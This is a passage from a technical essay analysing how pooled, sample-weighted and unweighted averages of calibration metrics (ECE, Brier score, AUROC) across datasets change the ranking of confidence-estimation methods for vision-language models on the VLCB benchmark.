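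The sample-weighted mean splits the difference between the pooled and unweighted figures into two parts:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{unweighted}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} = \underbrace{(\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{weighted}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}})}_{\text{cancellation}} + \underbrace{(\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{unweighted}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{weighted}})}_{\text{weighting}} .$$

Cancellation is never negative, while the weighting part can have either sign. Khanmohammadi and colleagues publish the pooled and unweighted figures but not the sample-weighted ones. The sample-weighted means here are calculations from their rounded per-dataset results and the number of questions for which all eight methods returned a score. For P(I Know) with Qwen3-VL-8B, the working is:

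| Dataset | Questions | ECE (%) | Questions × ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 12,568 | 5.7 | 71,638 |
| POPE | 9,000 | 2.8 | 25,200 |
| GMAI-MMBench | 4,307 | 15.4 | 66,328 |
| MMMU-Pro, ten options | 1,717 | 41.5 | 71,256 |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | 1,711 | 25.5 | 43,631 |
| MME-Finance | 882 | 16.4 | 14,465 |
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 56 | 17.3 | 969 |
| Total | 30,241 | | 293,485 |

Dividing 293,485 by 30,241 gives 9.7%. The same calculation with P(I Know)'s Brier scores gives 18.0%. This matches the published pooled value, as expected, because errors in Brier scores cannot cancel when datasets are pooled. The match suggests that the question counts correspond to the per-dataset results.

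Here is the split for three probes and the three methods that need no training, all with Qwen3-VL-8B. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and small mismatches come from rounding.

| Method | Pooled ECE | Sample-weighted ECE | Unweighted ECE | Cancellation | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternalInspector | 5.4 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| P(I Know) | 7.5 | 9.7 | 17.9 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
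| BICR | 8.9 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Prompt Ensembles | 19.8 | 20.6 | 35.8 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| Self-Probing | 24.4 | 24.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 | 11.8 |
| P(True) | 43.9 | 44.1 | 48.4 | 0.3 | 4.3 |

P(I Know) is 1.4 points better than BICR when the questions are pooled and 7.1 points worse when the datasets count equally. Weighting accounts for 7.8 points of that 8.4-point swing, and cancellation for only 0.6. The unweighted figures also leave out LLaVA-in-the-Wild, but removing its 56 questions changes the three probes' sample-weighted means by less than 0.02 points.

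Pooling does not lower the calibration error of Self-Probing. Nearly all of its scores are above 0.8 whether or not the answers are correct, so it is overconfident on every dataset and has no underconfident errors to cancel the overconfident ones. Pooling also lowers the error of P(True) by almost nothing, even though P(True) is very badly calibrated. Its scores cluster near 0, far below the actual accuracy, and near 1, far above it. These opposite errors fall in different bins, so they do not cancel.

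Pooling affects the Brier score only through weighting, not through cancellation. With Qwen3-VL-8B, InternalInspector has a better pooled score than BICR (17.0% against 17.4%) but a slightly worse unweighted one (20.8% against 20.6%). Both margins are small, and the second is within the variation between training runs.

### Which errors offset each other

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also plot reliability diagrams, which show each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. A curve below the diagonal indicates overconfidence. With the five models combined, every method is overconfident on GMAI-MMBench, MME-Finance and both versions of MMMU-Pro. On POPE, the easy dataset, most of the curves show mild underconfidence, which offsets the overconfidence on the hard datasets when the results are pooled.

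P(I Know) follows this pattern with Qwen3-VL-8B. Its published results at a threshold of 0.5 imply that about 92% of the answers to ten-option MMMU-Pro received a score above that threshold, although only 37% were correct. Its cancellation of 2.2 points requires about 1.1 points of underconfidence. POPE can account for at most 0.8 of those points, its entire contribution to the sample-weighted mean. The rest must come from other datasets, most likely GQA, which has the most questions and is the second easiest.

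The previous section's estimate of 90.1% for Prompt Ensembles' mean confidence on POPE assumed that the method was overconfident in every bin. If that were true on every dataset, its pooled and sample-weighted ECEs would be equal, but they differ by 0.8 points. Underconfidence throughout POPE would explain the whole difference, because pooling would subtract POPE's 0.4-point contribution instead of adding it. Mean confidence on POPE would then be about 87.3%, still close to the values for the other datasets.

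### How cancellation affects BICR's lead

With Qwen3-VL-8B, cancellation is small next to weighting. With some of the other models it is large enough to decide which method looks better. The table compares BICR with InternalInspector, the runner-up on pooled ECE:

| Model | BICR, pooled (%) | BICR, sample-weighted (%) | InternalInspector, pooled (%) | InternalInspector, sample-weighted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
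| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.9 | 10.5 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 5.6 | 11.6 | 13.8 | 15.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 7.9 | 13.0 | 10.6 | 13.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.0 | 10.6 | 4.3 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 8.8 |
| Average | 7.1 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 10.2 |

BICR's pooled ECE is 1.2 points lower than InternalInspector's, but its ECE is about half a point higher when each dataset is scored separately and the scores are averaged in proportion to dataset size. Both comparisons give every question the same weight, so the change comes from cancellation alone. On average, cancellation lowers BICR's error by 3.7 points and InternalInspector's by 1.9.

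LLaVA-NeXT-13B is the most extreme case. BICR's pooled ECE of 5.6% is lower than its ECE on every dataset except POPE, where it is 2.4%. On the other datasets, its ECE ranges from 10.5% on GQA to 36.5% on MME-Finance. Someone who read only the pooled figure would badly underestimate how unreliable BICR's scores are on financial charts.

This doesn't make InternalInspector better calibrated overall. The half-point difference is small, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that even the pooled lead was not statistically significant. BICR is clearly ahead when the datasets count equally, with an average ECE of 13.8% against 18.0%. Its average pooled Brier score is also better, at 18.4% against 19.9%, and cancellation cannot have produced that lead. But the pooled ECEs alone are weak evidence that BICR's scores are closer to the true probabilities on a given kind of question.

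P(I Know) has an average sample-weighted ECE of about 11.1% if one figure is corrected. The previous section described a 23-point rise in its ECE with LLaVA-NeXT-13B between the two versions of MMMU-Pro, based on a value of 59.6% for the ten-option version. With that value, the six datasets would average 30.0%, but the published average is 26.7%, which a value of 39.6% would give exactly. The rise was therefore probably 3 points. The values behind the 16-point rise with Qwen3-VL-8B are consistent with the published average for that model.

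### Merging the models as well

The proof doesn't depend on the groups being datasets, so it also holds when they are models. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues merged the five models' answers, BICR's ECE was 5.6%, compared with an average of 7.1% for the models separately. The comparison is fair because the models have nearly equal numbers of questions, which makes the plain average almost identical to the sample-weighted mean.

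Part of the fall comes from merging training runs as well. The 7.1% is an average over five training runs of the probe for each model, whereas the 5.6% pools the scores from all 25 runs, so an overconfident run can offset an underconfident one. InternalInspector's ECE falls less, from 8.3% to 7.8%, so BICR's lead grows from 1.2 points to 2.2. Anyone who deploys a probe will normally use one run with one model, so the average is closer to the error they should expect.

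Self-Probing's calibration error rises from an average of 27.5% to 28.1% when the benchmarks are merged. The inequality rules out an increase if both calculations use the same answers and the same bins, so one or the other must differ. The merged figure may include answers that the average left out because another method had returned no score for them. The discrepancy is only 0.6 points and doesn't affect any comparison here, but it shows that the inequality can also be used to check published results.

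### Calibration within groups

The constant confidence of 0.7 in the earlier example is perfectly calibrated when the two datasets are pooled, but it is off by 20 points on each one. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, machine learning theory and question answering have each studied this situation, using definitions that suit different purposes.

Multicalibration is the most demanding of them. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it as a protection against discrimination, with examples such as predicting loan repayment or a cancer diagnosis. A predictor can be calibrated for a population as a whole while it overestimates the risk for one subgroup and underestimates it for another. To rule this out, one chooses a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of subsets of the population and an error tolerance $\alpha$. The predictor is $\alpha$-multicalibrated if, for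 every set $S$ in the collection and every score $v$,

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y - c \mid c = v,\ i \in S\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha ,$$

apart from a fraction of at most $\alpha$ of each set, which the definition allows one to ignore. The sets may overlap. For a VLM, one set could contain all medical images and another all multiple-choice questions, and GMAI-MMBench would belong to both. If the sets are the two datasets in the example, the rival meets the condition with $\alpha = 0.05$, while the constant 0.7 fails it for any $\alpha$ below 0.2.

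The main positive result is that, for any collection of large subsets, a multicalibrated predictor exists that is only slightly more complex than a description of the subsets. It can be built by repeatedly correcting errors in the scores. Suppose that, within some set, the answers with a particular score make up at least a share $s$ of the population, and that score is off by at least $\delta$ on average. Shifting it by the average error lowers the expected Brier score by at least $s\delta^2$. Because the Brier score lies between 0 and 1, there can be at most $1/(s\delta^2)$ such corrections. A correction for one set may disturb the calibration of an overlapping set, but the overall Brier score still falls. The sets must be large because a tiny set has too little data to determine whether its scores are wrong.

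Grouping loss measures how much is lost when questions with different chances of a correct answer share a score. *Beyond calibration* (2022) studies it in neural networks. Let $q$ be the true probability that an answer is correct given everything in the input, and let $r(c)$ be the accuracy among all answers with score $c$. The expected Brier score then has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(c-y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c - r(c))^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(r(c) - q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}} .$$

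For the Brier score, grouping loss is the variance of $q$ among answers with the same score, averaged over the scores. Other scoring rules have their own version of this variance. If every question within a dataset has the same chance of a correct answer, the example splits up as follows:

| Confidence | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on both | 0.0000 | 0.0400 | 0.1700 | 0.2100 |
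| 0.95 on easy, 0.55 on hard | 0.0025 | 0.0000 | 0.1700 | 0.1725 |

Calibration loss can therefore be zero even when the scores have large errors. Relabelling the scores cannot fix these errors, because replacing every 0.7 with another number still gives the easy and hard questions the same score.

The difficulty in practice is that nobody observes $q$, only whether each answer turned out correct. *Beyond calibration* gets round this by dividing the inputs into regions $R$ and comparing accuracy between regions at the same score. For the Brier score, the law of total variance gives

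$$\mathrm{Var}(q \mid c) = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[q \mid c, R] \mid c\bigr) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(q \mid c, R) \mid c\bigr].$$

The first term depends only on the accuracy in each region, so it can be estimated. The second is unknown but never negative, which makes the first a lower bound. The raw estimate of the first term is too high and needs a correction, because small regions differ in measured accuracy by chance even when their true accuracies are the same. With this method, the study finds grouping loss in modern vision and language networks, especially when the test data differ from the training data. VLCB's medical, financial and college-level questions differ in this way from the data used to train its probes.

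In VLCB, the datasets could serve as the regions. The estimate would then be the variance in accuracy between datasets among answers with similar confidence, which pooled ECE leaves out.

*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) applies the idea to systems that answer questions in text. It starts from a practical complaint: calibration on average over all questions is hard to use for a decision about one of them. Its definition adds a function $g$ that assigns each question $x$ and answer $a$ to one of a finite number of groups, and requires

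$$P\bigl(y = 1 \mid c = p,\ g(x,a) = s\bigr) = p$$

for every score $p$ and group $s$. With a single group, this is the ordinary definition of calibration. With one group per dataset, it is calibration on every dataset.

The main result is a family of methods that adjust a model's existing scores within each group, with guarantees that don't depend on how the scores are distributed. The tests used confidence scores that language models such as Mistral and Gemma stated when prompted. The groups depend only on the question and the answer, which are both available when the system is in use, so $g$ can sort a question automatically and the user doesn't need to know which benchmark it resembles.

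### When overall calibration is enough

One can object that users don't need calibration on each dataset. Suppose a user sees a confidence of 0.7 and has no idea which dataset the question resembles. If questions arrive in the same proportions as in the test, 70% of the answers with that score are correct, so 0.7 is exactly the probability the user should assign. The user cannot detect the 20-point errors on the two datasets. On this view, cancellation is not a flaw in pooled ECE, because the cancelled errors never mislead anyone.

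The argument is valid, but it relies on the proportions staying the same. If 90% of the questions come from the easy dataset, 86% of the answers scored 0.7 are correct. If 90% come from the hard one, only 54% are. With a share $w$ of easy questions, the constant method's pooled ECE is

$$|0.7 - (0.5 + 0.4w)| = 0.4\,|w - 0.5| ,$$

while the rival's is 0.05 whatever the mix. The constant score is better only when $w$ lies between 37.5% and 62.5%. The inequality generalises this. Pooled ECE is at most a weighted mean of the datasets' ECEs, and a weighted mean is at most its largest member. A method with an ECE of no more than 0.05 on each dataset therefore has a pooled ECE of no more than 0.05 on any mixture of them, as long as each dataset's own questions stay the same. A low pooled ECE on one mixture guarantees nothing about another.

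VLCB's mixture, 71% of which comes from GQA and POPE, doesn't represent any particular group of users. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say these two datasets are prominent because earlier research used them widely, and that keeping them prominent makes results easier to compare. That is a sensible reason for building a test set this way, but not a reason to expect the same share of any user's questions to resemble these datasets.

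The assumption that the user can't tell the questions apart is also unrealistic for these benchmarks. A doctor who uploads a scan knows that it isn't an everyday photograph. If a user accepts any answer with at least a 60% chance of being correct, the constant 0.7 leads them to accept every answer, even on the hard questions, where half of the answers are wrong. With the other method's scores, they correctly accept the answers to easy questions and reject the answers to hard ones. Even a user who knows nothing about the question benefits, because the confidence method can give easy and hard questions different scores.

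The objection is stronger when neither the user nor the method can recognise the groups. The judge in the previous section, who could only guess which questions were hard, was calibrated overall but 15 points off on each kind. No adjustment could remove those errors without better information about difficulty. If the groups are small enough, no method can be calibrated within each of them. VLCB's models always give the same answer to the same question, so with one question per group the only calibrated scores would be 0 and 1, and assigning them would require knowing which answers are correct.

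## What equal weighting does

In an unweighted average over VLCB's datasets, one question about a financial chart counts as much as 14 questions from GQA, because MME-Finance has 892 questions and GQA has 12,568. The case for averaging this way rests on three claims:

1. The size of a dataset is an accident of how people built it.
2. Each dataset stands for one kind of task.
3. Each kind of task matters equally.

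If all three are true, each dataset should count equally. None of them is quite true of VLCB.

### Size, kind and importance

The number of questions a dataset contributes to VLCB depends partly on which answers its creators publish and which of its questions VLCB includes. GMAI-MMBench supplies 15% of VLCB's test questions because its creators published answers only for its validation set. They withhold the answers to about 21,300 more questions for a leaderboard. If they released those answers and Khanmohammadi and colleagues added the questions, medicine would make up about half of the benchmark, even though people's need for medical answers would be the same. MME-Finance shrank from 1,171 questions to 892 when Khanmohammadi and colleagues left out three categories of open-ended question.

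Showing that dataset size is a poor weight doesn't show that equal weights are good. Equal weighting ignores that a method's error can be estimated more precisely on a large dataset than on a small one. It also makes the summary depend on how many datasets of each kind were included, which, like their sizes, is an accident of how the collection was put together.

Datasets correspond even less closely to kinds of task. MMMU-Pro's subjects range from art theory to pharmacy, and GMAI-MMBench includes more than 40 clinical tasks in fields such as radiology, dermatology and surgery. Either could reasonably be split into several datasets, while GQA and POPE are similar enough to be merged into one.

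Few users care equally about every kind of task. A hospital cares about medical images and a bank about charts. Equal weighting is still a reasonable default for people who don't know how a model will be used, since any other weights would need a justification, but the result depends on how the tasks are divided into kinds. Medicine gets a sixth of the weight if the kinds are the six datasets in VLCB's average, a quarter if they are four subject areas (everyday photographs, medicine, finance and college problems), and a ninth if they are three question formats (yes/no, multiple choice and free answer) with equal weights inside each format.

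### MMMU-Pro counts twice

VLCB's six-dataset average double counts MMMU-Pro by including its four-option and ten-option versions as separate datasets, although they share a pool of questions. Together, the two versions supply 11% of the test questions but receive a third of the weight in the average.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues include both versions to test whether confidence methods still work as the number of options grows. That is a good reason to report both results, but not to count both in an average, because the second version adds very little information about which method is better. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the eight methods rank the same by ECE on both versions, except that SAPLMA and P(I Know) swap third and fourth place.

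The obvious repair is to average the two MMMU-Pro results first and then give MMMU-Pro one vote in five. For P(I Know) with Qwen3-VL-8B, the two ECEs of 41.5% and 25.5% become a single 33.5%, and the average over five datasets is

$$\frac{5.7 + 2.8 + 15.4 + 16.4 + 33.5}{5} = 14.8\%.$$

The same calculation for the other two probes, and for the Brier score, gives:

| Method | ECE, six datasets (%) | ECE, MMMU-Pro merged (%) | Brier, six datasets (%) | Brier, MMMU-Pro merged (%) |
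|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternalInspector | 9.8 | 8.3 | 20.8 | 19.8 |
| BICR | 10.8 | 11.1 | 20.6 | 20.1 |
| P(I Know) | 17.9 | 14.8 | 24.2 | 22.1 |

The ranking by ECE stays the same, although BICR's lead over P(I Know) falls from 7.1 points to 3.6. BICR narrowly beats InternalInspector for first place by Brier score when MMMU-Pro is counted twice, but narrowly trails it when MMMU-Pro is counted once. Both margins are too small to say which method is better.

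The effect on ECE is larger across all five models. Merging the two versions of MMMU-Pro reduces BICR's unweighted lead over InternalInspector from 4.2 points to 2.3. Removing MMMU-Pro reverses the lead, because on the other four datasets InternalInspector averages about 11.6% and BICR 12.1%. BICR's entire lead in unweighted ECE therefore comes from one pool of college-level problems. Its advantage on those problems is about 13 points, and there is no reason to think it is a fluke, but the published average includes it twice.

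POPE's 9,000 questions come in three parts of 3,000, which differ in how the absent objects in the questions were chosen. One part uses random objects, another uses common objects, and the hardest uses objects that often appear alongside the things in the picture. Someone could list these parts as three datasets, just as VLCB lists two versions of MMMU-Pro. This would raise POPE's share of the average from a sixth to three eighths without adding any questions.

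The effect of splitting POPE into three equal parts can be calculated for the Brier score from published figures, because the parts' scores must average to the score for the whole. With Qwen3-VL-8B, BICR and InternalInspector would tie at about 17.7%. For ECE, the calculation requires assuming that each part has the same error as POPE as a whole. On that assumption, the split would cut BICR's five-model lead over InternalInspector from 4.2 points to 2.6, or to 1.0 if MMMU-Pro were also merged.

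Dividing the same questions into more named benchmarks can change the unweighted average, but it doesn't change the pooled summary because the pool stays the same. The pooled summary's weakness is that sources with more questions count for more.

### Why small datasets look worse calibrated

Equal weighting also gives more influence to small datasets, where ECE tends to be too high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated method gives 10 answers a confidence of 0.7. On average seven are correct, but a given set may have five or nine correct. ECE takes absolute values, so it counts both deviations as error. Chance deviations therefore add up instead of averaging out, and the method gets an ECE above zero despite being perfectly calibrated.

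The size of this effect is easy to approximate. Let bin $k$ contain $n_k$ answers with confidence close to $p_k$, and let the method be perfectly calibrated. The accuracy in the bin then varies around $p_k$ with standard deviation $\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)/n_k}$. For a normal distribution, the mean absolute deviation is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the standard deviation, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}] \approx \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}}.$$

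If the answers are spread evenly over $K$ bins, then $n_k = n/K$ and

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\pi n}}\;\cdot\;\frac1K\sum_k\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}.$$

With ten bins centred on 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, the average of the square roots is 0.396 and $\sqrt{20/\pi}$ is 2.52. Their product is almost exactly 1, which leaves a simple rule:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

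| Answers | Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated method |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.129 |
| 100 | 0.100 |
| 892 | 0.033 |
| 9,000 | 0.011 |
| 30,241 | 0.006 |

For 60 answers, an exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 0.131. This checks the normal approximation, which might be inaccurate with only six answers in each bin.

The bias differs between methods. If all 60 answers had a confidence of 0.95, they would fall into one bin and the expected ECE would be only about 0.02. Small samples therefore inflate ECE more for a method that uses the whole range of scores than for one that gives nearly every answer the same high score. The bias also shrinks when a method is badly calibrated. If a bin's true gap is 30 points and the noise is 5, the noise almost never changes the sign of the gap, so it raises the measured gap about as often as it lowers it.

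For VLCB, the bias affects the unweighted average more than the pooled figure. With Qwen3-VL-8B's question counts, a perfectly calibrated method with evenly spread scores would have an expected pooled ECE of 0.6% and unweighted average of 1.9%. A small part of the gap between the two published summaries may therefore be noise. A small part of the cancellation in the previous section may also be noise, because chance errors on different datasets offset each other when the datasets are pooled. The same method would have an expected sample-weighted mean of 1.3%, so noise alone would produce 0.7 points of apparent cancellation.

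### Two corrections

Kumar and colleagues, in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), proposed a correction for a version of the calibration error that squares each bin's gap instead of taking its absolute value. Squaring makes the bias easy to calculate. The expected squared gap is the true squared gap plus the variance of the bin's accuracy, and that variance can be estimated from the data and subtracted:

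$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\left[\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_k)-\mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr)^2 - \frac{\mathrm{acc}(B_k)\bigl(1-\mathrm{acc}(B_k)\bigr)}{n_k-1}\right].$$

For a perfectly calibrated method, the corrected estimate averages to zero at any sample size, as long as all the scores in a bin are equal and each bin has at least two answers. A single estimate can be negative. In an experiment with the image-classification dataset CIFAR-10, the corrected estimates came much closer to the true error than the uncorrected ones. To guarantee a calibration error below 1.5%, the recalibrated scores could use only 15 bins under the uncorrected estimate, but 100 under the corrected one. Using 15 bins instead of 100 raised the mean squared error by 13%.

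Roelofs and colleagues, in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), studied the ordinary absolute-value ECE using simulations with a known true error, modeled on real models and datasets. They found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, as the derivation above predicts, and that it can lead people to choose the wrong recalibration method. Their alternative, ECE-sweep, assumes that accuracy should rise with confidence, and uses as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. ECE-sweep and the correction for squared gaps were both less biased than ordinary ECE. The correction did better for perfectly calibrated models, and ECE-sweep did better for miscalibrated ones. Whichever estimator they used, bins with equal numbers of answers gave more accurate results than bins of equal width.

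VLCB uses ordinary ECE with equal-width bins, so both findings apply to it, but both remedies have drawbacks. With equal-count bins, as the previous section showed, pooled ECE can exceed the sample-weighted mean. The sweep's assumption fails for some of VLCB's results. BICR's AUROC with DeepSeek-VL2 is below 50% on both versions of MMMU-Pro, so higher confidence tends to go with wrong answers. The sweep would probably stop at very few bins there and miss most of the error within them.

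A corrected estimate still doesn't show whether a method is calibrated. *T-Cal* (2022), which develops statistical tests of calibration, computed Kumar and colleagues' estimate for recalibrated image classifiers. The values were typically very small and had no clear relation to whether the classifiers passed the tests.

### Leaving out LLaVA-in-the-Wild

Qwen3-VL-8B has only 56 usable answers on LLaVA-in-the-Wild, VLCB's smallest dataset. With so few answers, even a perfectly calibrated method with evenly spread scores would have an expected ECE of about 13.4%. InternalInspector's ECE is 12.8%. SAPLMA, P(I Know) and BICR have ECEs of 17.2%, 17.3% and 18.0%, only slightly more than chance could produce. The three methods without training have ECEs of 32.8% or more, which chance can't explain. The dataset can reveal very bad calibration, but it can't distinguish the better probes from one another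 or from a perfectly calibrated method.

In a seven-dataset average, each of the excluded dataset's 60 questions would count as much as 209 questions from GQA. VLCB excludes this dataset by requiring at least 100 usable answers. Any minimum from 61 to 870 would exclude the same dataset, so the exact threshold doesn't affect the results. As a general rule, though, 100 is low. Noise alone could add about 10 points to the ECE of a dataset that barely qualified, and that dataset would still count as much as GQA.

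Excluding LLaVA-in-the-Wild leaves the average without any tasks that ask for open-ended answers, such as descriptions and explanations, because no other dataset in VLCB has them. Yet the average is meant to represent every kind of task equally. Including the dataset would only modestly reduce BICR's five-model lead over InternalInspector, from 4.2 points to 3.4. A better remedy would be to use more open-ended questions. About 900 would reduce the noise to the level of MME-Finance.

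### What a seventh dataset might show

An average over six datasets is uncertain for two different reasons. Each dataset contains a finite number of questions, so its own result is a little off. And the six datasets are a few out of many that the benchmark could have included. Let $s_d$ be the standard error of the result on dataset $d$, and let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true results across the kinds of dataset one cares about. If the $D$ datasets were a random sample of those kinds, the variance of the average would be

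$$\frac{\tau^2}{D} + \frac{1}{D^2}\sum_{d} s_d^2 .$$

More questions shrink only the $s_d$. Reducing the other term takes more datasets.

BICR's lead over P(I Know) with Qwen3-VL-8B shows how different the two terms can be. The lead is the difference between their ECEs, in percentage points:

| Dataset | BICR's lead |
|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, ten options | +29.0 |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | +19.2 |
| MME-Finance | +2.7 |
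| GMAI-MMBench | +2.1 |
| POPE | −4.7 |
| GQA | −6.0 |
| Average | +7.1 |

Sampling noise from the questions is small. The standard error of an ECE is at most about $\sqrt{0.25/n_d}$, which is 1.7 points on MME-Finance and less on the other datasets. The standard error of the six-dataset average is about 0.4 points for each method. Even if the two methods' errors were in opposite directions, a 95% interval for the lead would run from about 5 to 9 points.

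That interval only estimates how large the lead would be on new questions from the same six datasets. The lead has a standard deviation of 14.0 points across datasets, so the standard error of the average is $14.0/\sqrt6 = 5.7$. With only six values, the 95% interval for the average lead runs from about −8 to 22. For the lead on a single new dataset, the interval is wider, from about −32 to 46. These figures are rough because the six datasets are not a random sample and two of them are nearly the same. But they show that the average is of little use for predicting which method would be better calibrated on, say, satellite images.

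In VLCB's significance tests, Khanmohammadi and colleagues report that BICR's ECE under equal weighting is significantly lower than P(I Know)'s ($p < 0.001$) and InternalInspector's ($p = 0.007$). The tests compare 25 pairs of results, one for each combination of five models and five training runs, and every pair uses the same six datasets. They are evidence that BICR's lead would survive retraining the probes. They are weaker evidence about new models, because the five runs for each model share its weights and test questions, and they provide no evidence about new datasets.

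Someone who cares only about the kinds of question in these six datasets can ignore $\tau$ and use the narrow interval. Most readers of a benchmark, however, want to know how a method will do on other kinds of question.

### Other ways to weight datasets

There are other ways to weight benchmarks besides equally or by question count. The table applies several schemes to the same Qwen3-VL-8B ECEs. Lower is better throughout, and the ranks compare only these three methods.

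| Scheme | InternalInspector | BICR | P(I Know) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, six datasets (%) | 9.8 | 10.8 | 17.9 |
| Weights by precision (%) | 5.2 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| Random effects (%) | 9.8 | 10.8 | 17.9 |
| Average rank | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Worst dataset (%) | 19.7 | 13.7 | 41.5 |

Precision weighting gives each dataset a weight of $1/s_d^2$, so the noisiest results count least. With the approximation $s_d^2 = a_d(1-a_d)/n_d$, where $a_d$ is the model's accuracy, the weight grows with the number of questions $n_d$ and as accuracy approaches 100%, because outcomes then vary less. POPE and GQA together get 81% of the weight, more than their 71% share of the questions, and P(I Know) overtakes BICR. The scheme favors methods that are well calibrated on large, easy datasets. Precision is a poor reason to give POPE so much weight, because precision weighting is best for combining measurements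 of one quantity, and calibration errors on POPE and MMMU-Pro are different quantities.

Random-effects meta-analysis, a technique for combining separate studies, allows for true differences between datasets. Its weights are

$$w_d \propto \frac{1}{s_d^2 + \tau^2}.$$

This is precision weighting when $\tau$ is small, but the weights are nearly equal when $\tau$ is much larger than every $s_d$. VLCB is close to the second case, so the results match the unweighted averages to one decimal place. The best statistical argument for equal weighting is probably that when datasets differ by far more than chance would explain, extra questions from one dataset are a poor substitute for another dataset.

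Random effects would also treat LLaVA-in-the-Wild more gradually than a cut-off at 100, giving it about half of GQA's weight for InternalInspector. But reweighting can't remove the upward bias in LLaVA-in-the-Wild's ECE, and the formula assumes that the datasets are independent, so MMMU-Pro would still count twice. A comparison of two methods should apply the formula to the differences between them, because otherwise each method gets its own $\tau$ and therefore its own weights.

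Another approach ignores the sizes of the errors and keeps only the order of the methods. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, reviewed how researchers compare learning algorithms and recommended rank-based tests such as the Friedman test, which ranks several algorithms on each dataset and compares their average ranks. This rewards a method for winning often, by any margin. BICR's 29-point lead over P(I Know) on ten-option MMMU-Pro counts no more than P(I Know)'s 0.3-point lead over InternalInspector on POPE. Ranking keeps a single extreme dataset from dominating the comparison, but it also hides the kind of failure a user would most want to know about. Adding another method can also change the average ranks, even if no existing result changes.

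To compare two algorithms, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which keeps some information about the size of the differences by ranking them. Khanmohammadi and colleagues use the same test, but on models and training runs rather than datasets. Applied to the six differences between BICR and P(I Know) in the table above, it gives $p = 0.56$. Six datasets are barely enough for the test to reach the usual 5% threshold, since a method that won on all six would have a $p$-value of 2/64, or 0.03. With MMMU-Pro merged there are five datasets, and the smallest possible value is 2/32, or 0.06, so no method could reach the threshold, however large its lead.

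Finally, one can judge each method by its worst dataset. BICR ranks first on this measure, with an ECE of 13.7% on MME-Finance, while the worst dataset for both InternalInspector and P(I Know) is ten-option MMMU-Pro. The measure ignores every dataset but the worst, so improving a method on five of the six datasets may not change it. Its advantages are that listing a dataset twice has no effect and that the pooled ECE for any mixture cannot exceed the worst ECE, as the previous section showed. But it is the most sensitive of these schemes to small samples, because noise can easily make a small dataset look like the worst one. Including LLaVA-in-the-Wild would raise BICR's worst ECE from 13.7% to 18.0% on the basis of 56 answers.

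## Ranking answers within a dataset and between datasets

AUROC compares pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. Pooling datasets adds pairs whose two answers come from different datasets, and in VLCB these make up about three quarters of the total. A method can rank most of these added pairs correctly by giving lower scores on harder datasets, even if its scores don't distinguish correct from incorrect answers within a dataset.

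### Splitting the pairs

Suppose dataset $d$ has $n_d^+$ correct answers, $n_d^-$ incorrect ones and an AUROC of $A_d$. Over all datasets there are $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ incorrect answers. Pooled AUROC is an average over all $n_+ n_-$ pairs, so it splits exactly into an average over pairs from the same dataset and an average over pairs from different datasets:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{between}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sum_d n_d^+ n_d^-}{n_+ n_-}.$$

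Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs that come from a single dataset. The within-dataset term is an average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of pairs:

$$A_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_d n_d^+ n_d^-\,A_d}{\sum_d n_d^+ n_d^-}.$$

The between-dataset term is the share of the remaining pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score, with ties counting half.

Take two datasets of 1,000 questions each. The model is right on 90% of the first and 30% of the second, and a method gives every answer in a dataset the same score: 0.9 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Within each dataset every pair is a tie, so both AUROCs are 0.5. There are 1,200 correct and 800 incorrect answers, which form 960,000 pairs:

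- Of these, 900 × 100 + 300 × 700 = 300,000 come from a single dataset, so $\lambda$ is 0.3125.
- In 900 × 700 = 630,000 pairs, the correct answer comes from the easy dataset and has the higher score.
- In 300 × 100 = 30,000 pairs, the correct answer comes from the hard dataset and has the lower score.

The between-dataset AUROC is 630/660, or 0.955, and the pooled AUROC is

$$0.3125 \times 0.5 + 0.6875 \times 0.955 = 0.81.$$

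This score contains nothing except the name of the dataset. For two datasets of equal size with accuracies $a > b$, such a score has a pooled AUROC of

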